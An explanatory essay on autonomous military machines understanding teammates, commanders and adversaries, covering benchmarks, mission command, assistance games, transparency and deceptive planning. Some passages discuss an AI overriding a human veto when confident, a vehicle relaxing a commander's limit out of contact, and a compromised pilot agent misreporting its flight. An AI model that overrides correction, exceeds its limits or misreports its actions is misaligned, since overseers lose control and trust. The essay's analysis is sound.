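Madison, Novoseller and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Interactive Machine Learning for Future Command and Control*, written largely by US Army researchers, found that existing methods for planning with limited communication assume fairly predictable limits, such as messages arriving late or reaching only nearby machines. Jamming is less predictable. The researchers want systems that work out which piece of information would most reduce their uncertainty about what others will do, and then send or look for it. The same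 reasoning was behind the drive up the hill, but here it applies to a radio that may get only one message through.

### Off-road vehicles and AI pilots

In 2012 the Defense Science Board found that learning methods for navigation had worked in surroundings that were unstructured but static, or dynamic but structured. The evidence came from driverless-vehicle races run by DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency. In the original Grand Challenge, vehicles crossed a desert with no lanes to follow but little moving traffic. In the Urban Challenge, they drove among other cars, but on streets with lanes and rules. Most military vehicles have to operate in surroundings that are both unstructured and dynamic.

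DARPA's later work has made large gains on both sides of that divide. In its off-road programme, RACER, uncrewed vehicles drove more than 150 miles over Texas terrain in late 2023, at up to 30 miles per hour. The obstacles included trees, rocks, slopes and creek crossings, all of which are stationary.

In air combat, by contrast, everything moves quickly but there are few kinds of object. In DARPA's AlphaDogfight trials in 2020, a program built by Heron Systems beat an experienced F-16 pilot 5–0 in simulation. The simulator gave the program its opponent's exact position, so it did not have to cope with partial observation. In 2023 AI software flew a real aircraft, the X-62A, against a crewed F-16 at close range. DARPA reported that the safety pilots on board never had to take over during the dogfights, but it did not disclose who won.

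Aircraft can also adapt to sudden changes in their own condition. The Defense Science Board cited an earlier DARPA programme in which an unpiloted small-scale F-18 adjusted to the loss of a wing. The recovery was impressive, but the programme was designed to handle damage.

None of these results covers a village street where a market is packing up, a fight has started and some of the people moving about are hostile. In 2024, Madison and colleagues still listed modelling other agents' intentions in complex, dynamic situations as an open problem, and judged that existing methods were not robust under partial observation.

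### Learning the rules of an unfamiliar game

General-purpose AI models have improved much faster at working out situations they have never seen. The ARC-AGI-3 benchmark tests this with small puzzle games on a 64-by-64 grid of coloured cells. The player gets no instructions or stated goal, so it has to experiment to find out what its actions do and how to win. The score depends on how few actions it needs compared with people. According to *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026), humans could solve every game, while frontier models scored under 1% in March 2026.

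Scores then rose within months. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reported 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Opus 4.7. By late July, Claude Opus 5 had reached 30%, according to ARC Prize's *Results*. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the standard setup and 99.9% on an adapted one, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports the same kind of gap for two later models.

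| Model | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon (October 2026) | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (November 2026) | 70.3% | 100% |

In the standard setup, the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep, while the adapted setup preserves the model's internal reasoning between moves and compresses long histories. In a POMDP, an exact belief contains everything in the past that matters to the next decision, so the robot can safely discard the rest. The model in the standard setup has to write such a summary itself, and it loses whatever it leaves out. Much of the gap between the setups therefore seems to come from keeping track of the situation, which a robot also has to do on a long mission.

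On the adapted setup, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. When ARC Prize let it write and run code, it built its own tools for each game. For a maze with guards and moving patrols, it wrote one program to model the patrols and another to check its predictions against the observed game, a form of execution monitoring.

Such reasoning no longer requires a link to a data centre. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system that scored 75.56% on the public leaderboard while running on a single graphics processor with no internet access. The system tested its guesses about a game's rules with short batches of actions, then saved the rules it had confirmed and those it had ruled out. However, it had nine hours to work, and a processor of that class would suit a truck better than a small drone.

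The ARC-AGI-3 benchmark covers decisions made with an incomplete model fairly well, since a player starts without the rules. It doesn't cover a world that changes during planning, because the games are turn-based and nothing happens until the player acts. The grid is also free of smoke and sensor noise. *ARC-AGI-3* explains these choices as a way to test reasoning rather than reflexes or perception.

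It also leaves out hostile people. The patrols in the maze may block the player, but the games are deterministic, so a player who has learned a patrol's route can rely on it. Soldiers who noticed a robot timing their patrols would change their route.

The game also confirms that the player has found the right goal by ending the level. People give less reliable feedback. In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, Mowshowitz (2026) complains that GPT-6.2 Astra, the model that scored 100%, finds it extremely hard to work out what a user wants. This is one commentator's judgement, though Mowshowitz also describes other users' feedback as mostly negative. But the model scored 37.6% for alignment, four times the previous best, in a test by the research firm SemiAnalysis that Mowshowitz quotes, partly because it asked for permission before acting. Much of that gain came from healthcare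 and insurance tasks, where stopping to ask probably does far less harm than it would in a firefight.

Mistakes in the games also do little harm. A wrong move lowers the player's efficiency somewhat, and the possible controls include an undo button, so a player can find out what an object does by clicking on it. A weapon can't safely learn by trial and error whether a man is a threat, because a wrong guess may kill him.

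## Collaborators: understanding what teammates and commanders want

Collaborators are the easiest of the three groups for a machine to understand, though they are still hard. A teammate wants the machine to understand and will usually answer its questions and correct its mistakes, so the machine can rely on some trial and error.

The main difficulty is that people leave out whatever seems obvious to them. Barnes, Lakhmani and colleagues (2019), in *Issues in Human‒Agent Communication*, imagine someone telling a robot to put a glass of water down. A human helper would look for a table rather than drop the glass or stand it on the floor, and would ask only if there was no obvious place. Shattuck found similar trouble with orders between battalion and company commanders. People also change their minds, and two members of a squad can want different things at the same time.

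### What working together requires

Klein, Woods and colleagues (2004), in *Ten Challenges for Making Automation a Team Player in Joint Human-Agent Activity*, began with how people manage to work together. People who share a task enter into an agreement, often without saying so, which Klein and colleagues call the Basic Compact. Each person agrees to work towards the common goal, to clear up misunderstandings and to warn the others before dropping out. They also need three things from each other:

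- mutual predictability, so that each can plan around what the others will do
- directability, meaning that each can change what the others are doing when conditions or priorities change
- common ground, which is the knowledge, beliefs and assumptions that they share

Teammates have to maintain common ground constantly. During an Army exercise that Klein and colleagues observed, an important event appeared on a large shared display. The brigade commander couldn't tell whether one staff member had noticed it, so the commander called that person to check.

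These requirements can conflict. Suppose a robot learns to enter buildings first because its sergeant prefers it. A soldier from another squad, who expects robots to wait at the door, may then walk into its path. Klein and colleagues warned that more adaptable machines might be less predictable, and that operators might then hesitate to adapt their own habits to them. Coordination also takes time and effort. If a robot reported every change in its plans, its teammates would have to stop work to read the reports.

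In 2004, Klein and colleagues saw no existing or foreseeable automation that could fully enter into such an agreement. They thought agents might eventually join a team the way a young child or a novice can, taking words literally and missing nuance. Language models have since made machines much less literal, but a machine that talks well can still be hard to predict or redirect.

### An order that no longer fits

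Armies have long had to deal with orders that stop making sense once the fighting starts. Many Western forces use mission command, in which a commander states what to achieve and why, and subordinates decide how. *Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) traces this approach to the Prussian army of about 150 years ago. Mission command depends on the commander's intent, which in Australian doctrine includes the method as well as the purpose and end state.

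Suppose a captain tells an uncrewed engineering vehicle, which can tow wrecks and lay matting over mud, to keep the bridge open for a convoy of fuel trucks. An hour before the convoy is due, its leader finds the road mined and turns off towards a ford three miles upstream. The vehicle picks up the change from the convoy's radio messages but can't reach the captain.

Suppose an autonomous vehicle is ordered to clear a bridge for a convoy, but the convoy will now cross at a ford instead. If the vehicle follows the order literally, it will spend the night clearing a bridge that no truck will use. To follow the intent, it has to recognize that the order assumed the convoy would use the bridge, and then infer the purpose of the crossing. If the purpose was to get fuel to a battalion before dawn, the vehicle could be more useful at the ford, where one truck stuck in the mud would hold up all the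 others. It also has to check whether it has the authority to leave the bridge, and tell someone that it is going.

But the captain may have had other reasons for wanting the bridge open. Ambulances may be due from the other direction at dawn, and she may have mentioned only the convoy because it was coming first. Her order fits either reading. A fuller statement of intent would help. If the end state included a usable bridge at dawn, the vehicle could weigh that goal against its reasons for leaving.

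Engineers can give a machine such a statement as a set of priorities. Barnes and colleagues note that a military intent usually has several parts, such as taking an objective quickly and with little loss of life. They describe IMPACT, a US military planning system for several uncrewed vehicles, in which the operator chooses a type of mission and sets priorities for criteria like timeliness and sensors. The software then produces plans and shows how well each one meets those priorities. At the bridge, the captain could rank the fuel delivery above the state of the crossing. However, the ranking would include only the criteria somebody thought to enter, and the ambulances wouldn't be among them. A language model might bring up ambulances unprompted, but it would still lack information on whether any were coming tonight.

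### How much of mission command a machine can manage

Hepworth and colleagues compare the principles of mission command in the doctrines of NATO and five countries. They present the comparison alongside Bunker's 2020 assessment of which principles a machine can meet.

| Principle | What it involves | Can a machine meet it? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mutual trust | Confidence in both directions, built on shared experience | No |
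| Shared understanding | The same picture of the problem, the purpose and the risks | Yes and no |
| Commander's intent | Acting towards the purpose and end state | Yes and no |
| Mission orders | Working out how to reach a stated result | Yes and no |
| Disciplined initiative | Acting independently within the limits of the intent | Yes and no |
| Risk acceptance | Managing the risks of acting and of not acting | Yes |
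| Competence | Being able to do the task | Yes |

The verdicts are mixed mostly because the tasks differ. A machine can follow a simple order well enough, but a broad mission contains many implied actions that it may misinterpret. These are one assessor's judgements rather than test results, and they predate machines that can discuss an order.

Mutual trust gets a "no" because a commander can become confident in a machine, but the machine can't have confidence in the commander. This may matter less than it seems to. Human subordinates need to trust their commander partly because the commander might blame them for using their initiative and so harm their careers, which isn't a concern for an engineering vehicle.

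The "yes" for risk acceptance looks too generous. Hepworth and colleagues justify it by saying that machines can quantify risk and choose a course of action. But risk estimates are useful only if they are well calibrated, and somebody still has to answer for the outcome. When the vehicle calculates a 10% chance that the ford will flood, the captain is responsible for accepting that risk.

Hepworth and colleagues want "meaningful human command" to replace meaningful human control as the standard for such systems, and they illustrate the idea with a fictional evacuation. An uncrewed vehicle carries an unconscious soldier to surgery along a partly covered route. The commander tells it to put concealment before speed, and to send a recommendation if a deviation would add more than 5% to the journey time. When the vehicle raises more dust than expected, it slows down, which adds 2–3%, and reports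 this. Then a fallen tree forces a detour that would add 7%. The vehicle sends a message that doesn't get through, then takes the detour anyway. The commander approves the detour once contact returns.

Hepworth and colleagues present the detour as what a commander would expect of a human team. That seems right in this case, because the limit was there to get the soldier to surgery quickly, and waiting beside the tree would have defeated its purpose. But the vehicle relaxed its limit when nobody could object, and some limits exist for reasons a vehicle doesn't know. If the commander had told it to stay west of the river without explaining that friendly troops had mined the east bank, a vehicle that reasoned the same way might drive the casualty into the mines. Commanders therefore have to specify which limits a vehicle may relax when the radio fails. The story is also fiction, so it isn't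 evidence that a real vehicle would make as good a choice.

### Learning what someone wants while helping them

The vehicle at the bridge doesn't know exactly what the captain wants. Researchers including Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, have built this uncertainty into a formal model called an assistance game. A person and a machine act in the same world and receive the same reward, which depends on a quantity θ that represents what the person wants. The person knows θ, but the machine starts with only a prior over its possible values. For the machine, the game is a POMDP in which θ is part of the hidden state, so everything the person does or says can change the machine's belief about θ.

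Ordinary inverse planning assumes that a person acts as they would if no machine were learning from them. In an assistance game, the person knows that the machine is learning and has a reason to teach it. A scout who wants a robot to learn that cover matters more than speed might take a much longer route through the trees on the first day, even if the open road is safe.

The model also gives the machine a reason to accept correction. Suppose the vehicle assigns a 70% probability to the captain wanting the bridge only for the convoy, and 30% to her needing it for ambulances too. Compared with staying, leaving for the ford is worth +10 if only the convoy matters and −30 if ambulances are coming. Leaving without permission is then worth 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 30 = −2 on average, so staying is better. But if the vehicle can reach the captain and propose leaving, she will veto the move only if ambulances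 are coming, and the average rises to 0.7 × 10 = 7. In general, if U is the value to the person of the action that the machine proposes,

E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0)

The left side is the expected result if the person decides, and the right side is the expected result if the machine decides alone. A machine that is unsure what someone wants therefore never does worse by letting them decide, as long as they judge correctly and the delay does no harm.

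Critics object that this reason to defer disappears once the machine is very confident. Suppose the vehicle is 99% sure that only the convoy matters, and the captain, who is tired and far away, gives the wrong answer one time in five. If she vetoes the move, the probability that ambulances are coming rises only from 1% to about 4%. Leaving is still worth more than 8 on average, so the vehicle overrides her. If the 99% is accurate, overriding her will usually turn out well. But the vehicle may be that confident only because its designers hardly considered ambulances, and then it will override her when she is trying to correct their mistake.

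Defenders reply that designers should give the machine a broad prior, which leaves room for purposes they haven't thought of, and that the machine should treat a veto as strong evidence that it has missed one. This would fix the bridge case. But a purpose nobody has listed has no stated value, so the designers must decide by hand how heavily a veto counts. If they make it outweigh everything else, they have in effect written a rule that the machine must obey a veto. For irreversible actions, it seems better to write that rule directly, since it is easier to check.

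Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem also applies to assistance games, since the machine still has to make assumptions about how the captain's words and actions relate to what she wants.

### People have to read the machine too

The captain also needs to know what the vehicle is going to do. In *How to make automated systems team players*, Christoffersen and Woods (2002) argued that designers must ensure from the start that users can see what an automated agent is doing and will do next, and can easily redirect it when they see a need.

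Without that information, people tend to explain a machine's behaviour as they would a person's. Hepworth and colleagues imagine a supply vehicle that joins an infantry platoon and keeps following the platoon sergeant. The soldiers might well decide it has grown attached to the sergeant, when a quirk in its reward function makes it favour a familiar beacon. This mistake is harmless until somebody relies on it, perhaps by assuming the vehicle would come to the sergeant's aid.

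A machine can also mask a problem by compensating for it. If ice on a wing causes uneven lift, an autopilot may correct for it without telling the crew, who find out only when the autopilot nears the limit of what it can correct. They may then take over too late and unprepared. Designers usually respond by adding an alarm at a fixed threshold, but Klein and colleagues argue that such alarms tend to go off too early or too late because they ignore the context. The 5% limit in the evacuation story has this weakness. It would trigger a message about a safe detour that added 6%, but not about one that added 4% and passed an enemy post.

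Transparency displays give people more to go on. A model used at the US Army Research Laboratory has three levels, covering what the agent plans to do, its reasons, and the outcome it predicts, with an estimate of how likely that is. At the bridge, a display with all three might read:

- Moving to the ford
- Convoy has changed route, and fuel has priority over the bridge
- Arrival at 03:40, with an 80% chance of keeping the ford clear until the last truck is across

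The captain could tell from the reasons that the vehicle knows nothing about the ambulances.

Barnes and colleagues report that researchers tested this model in three military tasks, which were defending a perimeter, supporting an infantry squad and planning a convoy's route. Operators with more transparent displays became better at judging when to accept the agent's suggestions and when to reject them. Their trust in the agent stayed the same or rose, even though the displays revealed its limitations. But each trial presented a static situation, unaffected by earlier trials, so the results don't show how well people can use such a display as events unfold.

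Explanations can also lead people to trust a machine more than they should. In another experiment that Barnes and colleagues describe, people trusted robots that were sometimes wrong, as long as the robots could explain their suggestions. The explanations may have helped people catch the errors, but it would be dangerous if they only made the robots sound competent. Lyons, Sycara and colleagues (2021), in *Human–Autonomy Teaming*, cite a study in which compliance doubled when people could see why a route planner recommended redirecting a drone. Compliance had previously been correlated with trust in the planner, but the correlation disappeared once people could see the reasons. This suggests, encouragingly, that people were judging the reasons themselves, though a convincing reason for a bad route might have had the same effect.

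Reading displays can also add to people's workload. The infantry squad's display used a few icons that soldiers could read at a glance, whereas the IMPACT displays compared whole plans. For driverless cars, Barnes and colleagues advise against displays that suggest an immediate action, because the driver may intervene when it would be safer not to.

### A program in the pilot's seat

Some of the most detailed evidence on mixed teams comes from a drone simulator in Arizona, in work funded by the Office of Naval Research. A crew of three flies a simulated drone and photographs targets, communicating only by text chat. The navigator sends the pilot details of the next target, the pilot agrees on a height and speed with the photographer, and the photographer tells both whether the picture was good.

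*The Evolution of Human-Autonomy Teams in Remotely Piloted Aircraft Systems Operations* (Demir, McNeese and Cooke, 2019) reviews three experiments with this simulator. One tested whether crews act differently when they merely believe their pilot is a machine. In ten of the twenty teams, researchers told the navigator and photographer that a program was flying the drone, when the pilot was really another participant. Compared with crews who knew their pilot was human, these crews liked the pilot more, reported a lower workload and made more suggestions, but they planned less and photographed their targets less efficiently. Part of the shortfall in mixed teams may therefore arise because people treat a machine differently from a human teammate.

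*Synthetic Teammates as Team Players* (Cooke, Demir and McNeese, 2016) describes an experiment in which a real program took over as pilot. The program was built on a model of human cognition and had a vocabulary of 58,000 words. It was the pilot for ten teams. For another ten the pilot was a human novice, and for a further ten it was an experimenter trained to ask for information and pass it on at the right moment. Each team flew five missions of up to 40 minutes, starting each with 1,000 points and losing points for mistakes.

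| Average result | Program as pilot | Novice pilot | Trained pilot |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Team score | 293 | 249 | 398 |
| Pilot's own score | 608 | 765 | 854 |
| Efficiency at each target | 820 | 866 | 939 |
| Observers' rating of teamwork (1 to 5) | 2.25 | 2.26 | 3.17 |

The researchers had expected the teams with the program to do worst. Those teams handled targets less efficiently than the teams with novice pilots, but their team scores did not differ by a statistically significant amount. With only ten teams of each kind, the experiment could easily have missed a real difference. In four missions the program stopped responding to its crew, so the researchers had to estimate the missing team scores.

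The program did much worse with people than with other software. In 120 test runs with simple software partners, it scored 889, well above the novice pilots' average, but with human teammates it averaged 608. Testing it only with software would have greatly overstated how good a teammate it was.

The teams with trained pilots did best, although their navigators and photographers were ordinary participants, as in the other teams. One crew member who asks the right questions at the right time can apparently improve the whole crew. According to Demir and colleagues, the program could identify what it needed for its own task but didn't identify in time what its teammates needed. Members of the teams with the program mostly requested information from each other, while members of the all-human teams more often volunteered it. Over the five missions, scores rose in the teams with trained pilots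 and fell in the teams with the program.

The program's English is long out of date, because its crewmates had to follow a template when they wrote to it and a current language model wouldn't need one. But language models still showed the same failure to volunteer information in the simulated-house tests of 2026.

The last of the three experiments added breakdowns. Twenty teams flew ten missions with an experimenter as the pilot, imitating the limited program. Sometimes a display lost data, and sometimes the pilot misunderstood a message or failed to anticipate what the crew needed. In the final mission, a simulated cyber-attack made the pilot fly to a dangerous site while claiming otherwise. Over time, the teams overcame more of the display failures but fewer of the pilot's failures. They did poorly against the attack and did not learn to recognise when the pilot's messages no longer matched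 its flying.

### Advisers that track what a team believes

A machine could also help a team by noticing when a member believes something false. DARPA's programme Artificial Social Intelligence for Successful Teams (ASIST) studied AI advisers in search-and-rescue missions simulated in the video game *Minecraft*. *Improving the State of the Art for Training Human-AI Teams* (2023) describes the programme's third study, in which each team had three people and either one AI adviser or none. The adviser analysed the team in real time and sent advice by chat.

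*Probabilistic Modeling of Human Teams to Infer False Beliefs* (2023) presents a model for this kind of task that treats each person's beliefs as a hidden variable and estimates them. Suppose a medic thinks a room is empty because she misread a sign on the door. An adviser that worked this out could tell her before she walked past a casualty. *Collective Intelligence in Human-AI Teams* (2022) instead has a separate agent shadow each person, and tests this approach in simulated teams.

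*A Causal Model of Theory of Mind in Conflict for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) objects that the advisers in the ASIST studies could do their job, perhaps even optimally, without theory of mind. For example, an adviser that repeated every discovery to everyone would correct the medic's mistake without ever detecting it. If teams with such an adviser rescued more people, that would show that the advice was useful, but it would be weak evidence that the adviser understood anyone. Limiting the adviser to a few messages would be more informative, because it would then have to work out who was missing what information.

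### When a wingman loses contact

Air forces want uncrewed aircraft that can fly alongside a crewed fighter. Defsec's *Teaming for success* (2025) lists "loyal wingman" and "collaborative combat aircraft" among the names for this idea. A fighter pilot can spare little attention for steering a second aircraft, so the wingman has to do much of its work alone. It may also have to operate without contact, because jamming, distance or bad weather can cut the link.

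Researchers in Sweden asked seven specialists, including four experienced fighter pilots, what they would do in that situation. In the scenario, set around 2040, the wingman is looking for possibly hostile vessels when the link fails. Three of the fighter pilots and a ground operator would let it continue as long as it seemed to be following its search plan. Two specialists in uncrewed aircraft would want it to abandon the mission and land or crash at a designated site, to protect people on the ground. The fourth fighter pilot would consider destroying it, to protect the information on board.

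All seven had the same mission, but they differed in how they ranked finishing it, keeping people safe and keeping secrets. A wingman that had learned what pilots usually want would probably keep searching, and might still be following its plan when its own pilot opened fire.

The specialists agreed much more closely about how the ground operator should hand the wingman over to the pilot, and expected to follow a standard procedure. This suggests that pilots should decide before take-off what happens if the link is lost, so that the wingman doesn't have to infer it. A plan can cover only the problems somebody foresaw, and the interviews didn't test whether a wingman could infer what to do about others. Several specialists also said they wouldn't trust a wingman they couldn't predict and might take control of it themselves, although they expected flying it to give them too much to do.

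## Adversaries: reading people who hide what they intend

Someone laying mines who knows that a drone is watching the road has a reason to act like a farmer. *Goal Recognition over Imperfect Domain Models* (2020) uses the term "keyhole recognition" for cases where people don't know that someone is trying to work out their goal. Its methods assume that the observed person is unaware of the observer or doesn't care. An adversary cares about being observed and benefits if the machine gets the goal wrong.

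Suppose 80% of attackers look up and down the road before they dig, and only 10% of other people do. If one digger in ten is an attacker, then by Bayes' rule a digger who looks around has a 47% chance of being one. Now suppose attackers learn that the machine uses this cue and suppress the habit, so that only 10% of them still look around. The cue is then equally common in both groups, and the chance that a digger who looks around is an attacker stays at 10%.

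| What the digger does | Correct probability of an attacker before the change | Correct probability after it | What a machine still using the old figures reports |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Looks around | 47% | 10% | 47% |
| Doesn't look around | 2% | 10% | 2% |

A machine with out-of-date figures overestimates the chance that someone who looks around is an attacker. It reports 47%, although nine in ten of these people are harmless. It also underestimates the chance for everyone else, reporting 2% for a group that now includes 90% of the attackers.

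Some cues are harder to suppress than others. A mine-layer can easily stop looking around, but still has to bring a mine. The most reliable evidence of an adversary's intent is therefore something the attack physically requires. This evidence often appears late, such as when the mine-layer is already burying the mine.

### Treating an opponent as chance

*Game Theory for Human–Machine Teaming*, an Australian Army article, warns against treating other people's decisions as chance. It calls this mistake the Robinson Crusoe fallacy, after the castaway who wrongly believed he was alone on his island. A single-agent method can find the shortest path to an objective, but it can't reliably find the safest one if an adversary is deciding which paths to make unsafe.

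Suppose a convoy can take a river road or a hill road, and an adversary lays one mine each night. So far, 70% of the mines have been on the river road. A planner that treats mines like landslides, which don't respond to its choices, will send every convoy over the hill, based on a predicted 30% chance of meeting a mine. Once the adversary notices, it will lay every mine on the hill road, and every convoy will meet one.

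The game-theoretic solution is instead a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player can do better by changing only their own. In this game's equilibrium, both sides choose a road at random with equal probability. The convoy then meets a mine half the time, whatever the adversary does.

Acting at random keeps the adversary from outguessing the convoy, but it also gives up any chance to exploit the adversary's habits. *How much does it help to know what she knows you know?* (De Weerd, Verbrugge and Verheij, 2013) describes the same trade-off in rock-paper-scissors. In a programming competition for that game, playing at random earned only an average score. The program that won in 2000 looked for patterns in its opponents' play and allowed for the possibility that they were doing the same.

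Bluffing is also part of good play. According to the Australian article, a machine that solves a game using uncertain estimates will sometimes act only to improve its own information or degrade the adversary's. It should expect the same from a competent opponent. Programs that beat people at chess, Go and poker account for opponents but assume pure competition. The article notes that self-play, a popular way to train such programs, can fail to find an equilibrium in games that mix conflict with cooperation. A robot working with its own squad against an enemy is in such a game.

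### What the adversary thinks the machine thinks

To guess which road the adversary will mine, the machine may have to estimate what the adversary expects the convoy to do. Estimates of other people's estimates are called nested beliefs.

Suppose convoys have mostly used the river road. An adversary who follows that record will mine the river road, so a machine that predicts this will take the hill road. An adversary who predicts the machine's choice will mine the hill road, and a machine that reasons one step further will go back to the river road, where it will drive onto a mine if the adversary was only following the record. Because each step reverses the choice, reasoning one step too far is as bad as stopping one step short.

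De Weerd and colleagues had simulated players compete in four games to test how much players gain from reasoning more deeply about their opponents. First-order players considered what their opponent believed and wanted, and second-order players also considered what the opponent thought about them. Both clearly beat opponents that reasoned less deeply, but third-order reasoning added much less.

Human adversaries may not reason even that far. *What Drives People's Choices in Turn-Taking Games, if not Game-Theoretic Rationality?* (2017) reports that people don't spontaneously start using higher-order reasoning, but used second-order reasoning much more often when they unknowingly played against a program that used it. A machine that outwits its opponents may therefore train them to think more deeply. In *HARBOR* (2025), a bidding agent built on the 2024 language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet did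 not always earn more when it had second-order theory of mind.

The hope in the Australian article that a few layers of belief are enough is based on *Best Response Convergence for Zero-sum Stochastic Dynamic Games* by Guan, Shames and Summers (2025). They gave one player the best strategy against an opponent who did nothing, then gave the opponent the best reply, and kept alternating. Each reply added a layer of belief, because each player had to estimate what the other believed. The value of the game stopped changing after a few rounds.

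The same researchers later applied the method to one spacecraft chasing another, in *Best Response Dynamics for Zero-Sum Dynamic Games with Partial-Asymmetric Information* (2026). They gave each chase a score that the pursuer tried to keep low and the evader tried to raise.

| What the players knew | Average cost |
| --- | --- |
| Both had perfect information | 38.47 |
| Noisy measurements, one round of replies | 107.54 |
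| Noisy measurements, eight rounds of replies | 104.52 |

Noisy measurements nearly tripled the cost, and seven more rounds of reasoning then lowered it by about 3%. In this game, better sensors would help the pursuer far more than deeper reasoning.

Guan and colleagues have no general proof that the process converges. Their players also know each other's aims and capabilities exactly, and are unsure only about position and speed. A player unsure of its opponent's aims would need a separate chain of beliefs for each possibility, and Guan and colleagues leave that much harder problem open. A machine watching a digger faces the harder problem, because the digger may not be an adversary at all. Against a known opponent, two orders of reasoning look like a sensible depth, with some randomness in case the opponent reasons to a different depth than expected.

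The US Navy has funded software of this kind. The Navy SBIR/STTR Transition Program's *Autonomous, Cooperative Behavior Amongst Unmanned Surface Vehicles* (2023) describes a system for crewless boats that track submarines. The system chooses the boats' moves based on how the adversary is most likely to behave and to perceive them, and some of the moves are meant to deceive. The project's listed milestones were all mathematical work or simulations, and a demonstration against a real submarine was still only a company goal.

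### Experiments on deception

Most research on deceptive planning reverses the goal recognition problem by looking for a route that makes the goal hard to infer. In *Deceptive Reinforcement Learning for Privacy-Preserving Planning*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2021) borrow military theorists Bell and Whaley's distinction between hiding the truth and showing something false. For example, a mine-layer who digs several holes hides which one contains the mine, while one who leaves a fake mine on another road shows something false.

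Every route has a last deceptive point, after which the true destination looks more probable than any other. An observer who can wait until then will usually identify the destination, so deception mainly delays the observer. It also makes the route longer. In some of Liu and colleagues' tests, an agent that deliberately moved irrationally travelled more than four times the shortest distance.

Liu and colleagues also showed 69 people partial routes, warned them that the agent might be hiding its destination, and asked them where it was going. After a quarter of the route, their guesses were close to random. After three-quarters, people watching the deceptive agents still favoured a wrong destination on average. People were less accurate overall than a simple algorithm that didn't account for deception.

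The warning also seems to have made people suspicious of honest agents. Early in the route, participants tended to think an honest agent was heading somewhere other than its real destination. The participants were earning $4 and had nothing at stake, so soldiers might try harder. But the result is a reason to be careful about telling an operator or a machine to expect tricks from everyone on a road that farmers also use.

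An observer can learn from repeated encounters. In *Repeated Deceptive Path Planning against Learnable Observer*, Cao, Xu and colleagues (2026) had agents make 400 journeys across a grid with five possible destinations. A neural network received roughly the first half of each journey, predicted the destination and then learned from the right answer. Deceptive routes that worked at first soon failed because they kept the same general shape. An agent that adjusted after each journey also failed to keep up with the observer. The most successful agent learned how the observer's predictions were changing and altered its routes in anticipation. This kept its destination hidden, though its journeys were slightly longer.

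In a version with pirates who used the guesses to chase the agent, every kind of agent became easier to catch as the observer gained experience, but the anticipating agent was still the hardest. Neither side's success would carry over directly to a war, because the observer learned the true destination every time, which an army often can't, and the agent saw the observer's guesses, which an army would try to keep secret.

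A machine can also look for signs of deception. One method checks whether a person's behaviour is inefficient for every goal the machine is considering. Someone who behaves this way may be hiding their goal, but they may also be lost, so the check is better used to lower the machine's confidence in its answer than to accuse anyone.

It also misses deceivers who move sensibly. *Signaling Friends and Head-Faking Enemies Simultaneously* (2019) describes plans in which everything the enemy observes fits a valid route to several goals, so the enemy can't tell which one is real. A machine observing such a plan can at best report that the goal is unclear. The same plans make the goal clear to friendly observers, which would matter for the Navy's boats, because a machine that misleads the enemy may otherwise confuse its own side.

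### Hostile acts and hostile intent

Armed forces already have rules for using force before an attack begins. A hostile act is an attack or other use of force. PHAP, an association of humanitarian professionals, defines hostile intent as a "threat of imminent use of force". Under the US Joint Chiefs of Staff's Standing Rules of Engagement, unit commanders have both a right and an obligation to defend their units against hostile acts and hostile intent.

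Hostile intent is narrower than intent in the ordinary sense because the threat must be imminent. A villager who intends to plant mines in the road next month isn't an imminent threat today. The rules also require that hostile intent be "demonstrated", so soldiers must rely on signs they can observe. An adversary can suppress those signs, and a harmless person can show them by accident.

The standing rules of engagement date from 1994 and were last updated in 2005, according to Just Security, but *Hegseth’s 'Stupid Rules of Engagement' Line and What ROE Actually Do* (2026) still describes them as the main reference for US forces. *Tackling Tough Choices* (Harvard Law School International Human Rights Clinic, 2016) criticizes the hostile-intent rule as too subjective and its definition of "imminent" as too broad. *When Looks Could Kill* (Gaston, 2017) accepts that a broad reading lets soldiers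 respond to critical threats, but warns that it can lead them to see threats too readily.

The Lieber Institute's *Understanding Self-Defense and the Law of Armed Conflict* (2021) argues that the imprecise definitions have also led many soldiers to confuse self-defence with the separate legal grounds for attacking targets in an armed conflict. An engineer would have to settle these questions before programming the rule, including how many seconds away a threat can be and still count as imminent.

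### Whether a machine should judge hostile intent

Hostile intent concerns a use of force that hasn't happened yet, so no sensor can record it. It is also very hard to measure how often judgements of hostile intent are right, because nobody can easily check them afterwards. If a machine shoots a man carrying a grenade, investigators who find the grenade still can't find out whether he would have thrown it.

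An adversary can also stage evidence, either to look harmless or to trick a machine into firing on a harmless person. A machine that wrongly infers hostile intent may start a fight before any commander has decided on one. The US military's *Operational Law Handbook* (2020) describes rules of engagement as partly a way to control this transition from peacetime to combat.

Soldiers face the same difficulties, and PHAP points out that their misjudgements of intent have endangered civilians. The argument therefore works against machines only if they judge worse than soldiers or if their mistakes do more damage. The damage may well be greater because many machines can run the same software, so a trick that fools one could fool them all, whereas soldiers may not all fall for the same trick.

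Defenders of autonomous weapons can reply that a machine doesn't need to judge intent at all. It could hold fire until its sensors detect a hostile act, because waiting would risk a machine rather than a soldier's life. This reply is strong when the machine is on its own. If a supply vehicle on an empty road lets a stranger walk right up to it and the stranger turns out to be an attacker, the army loses only a vehicle.

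The reply is much weaker if the machine is guarding people. Suppose a car approaches a checkpoint at 50 km/h. If the machine first sees it 200 metres away, and a bomb in it could kill the soldiers from 50 metres, the machine has about 11 seconds before the car is close enough to kill them. Waiting for a hostile act would mean waiting for the explosion, so the machine has to judge the driver's intent from the same evidence a soldier would use. The US rules make judging intent harder to avoid, since a commander obliged to defend the unit could hardly order the machine to wait until the bomb goes off.

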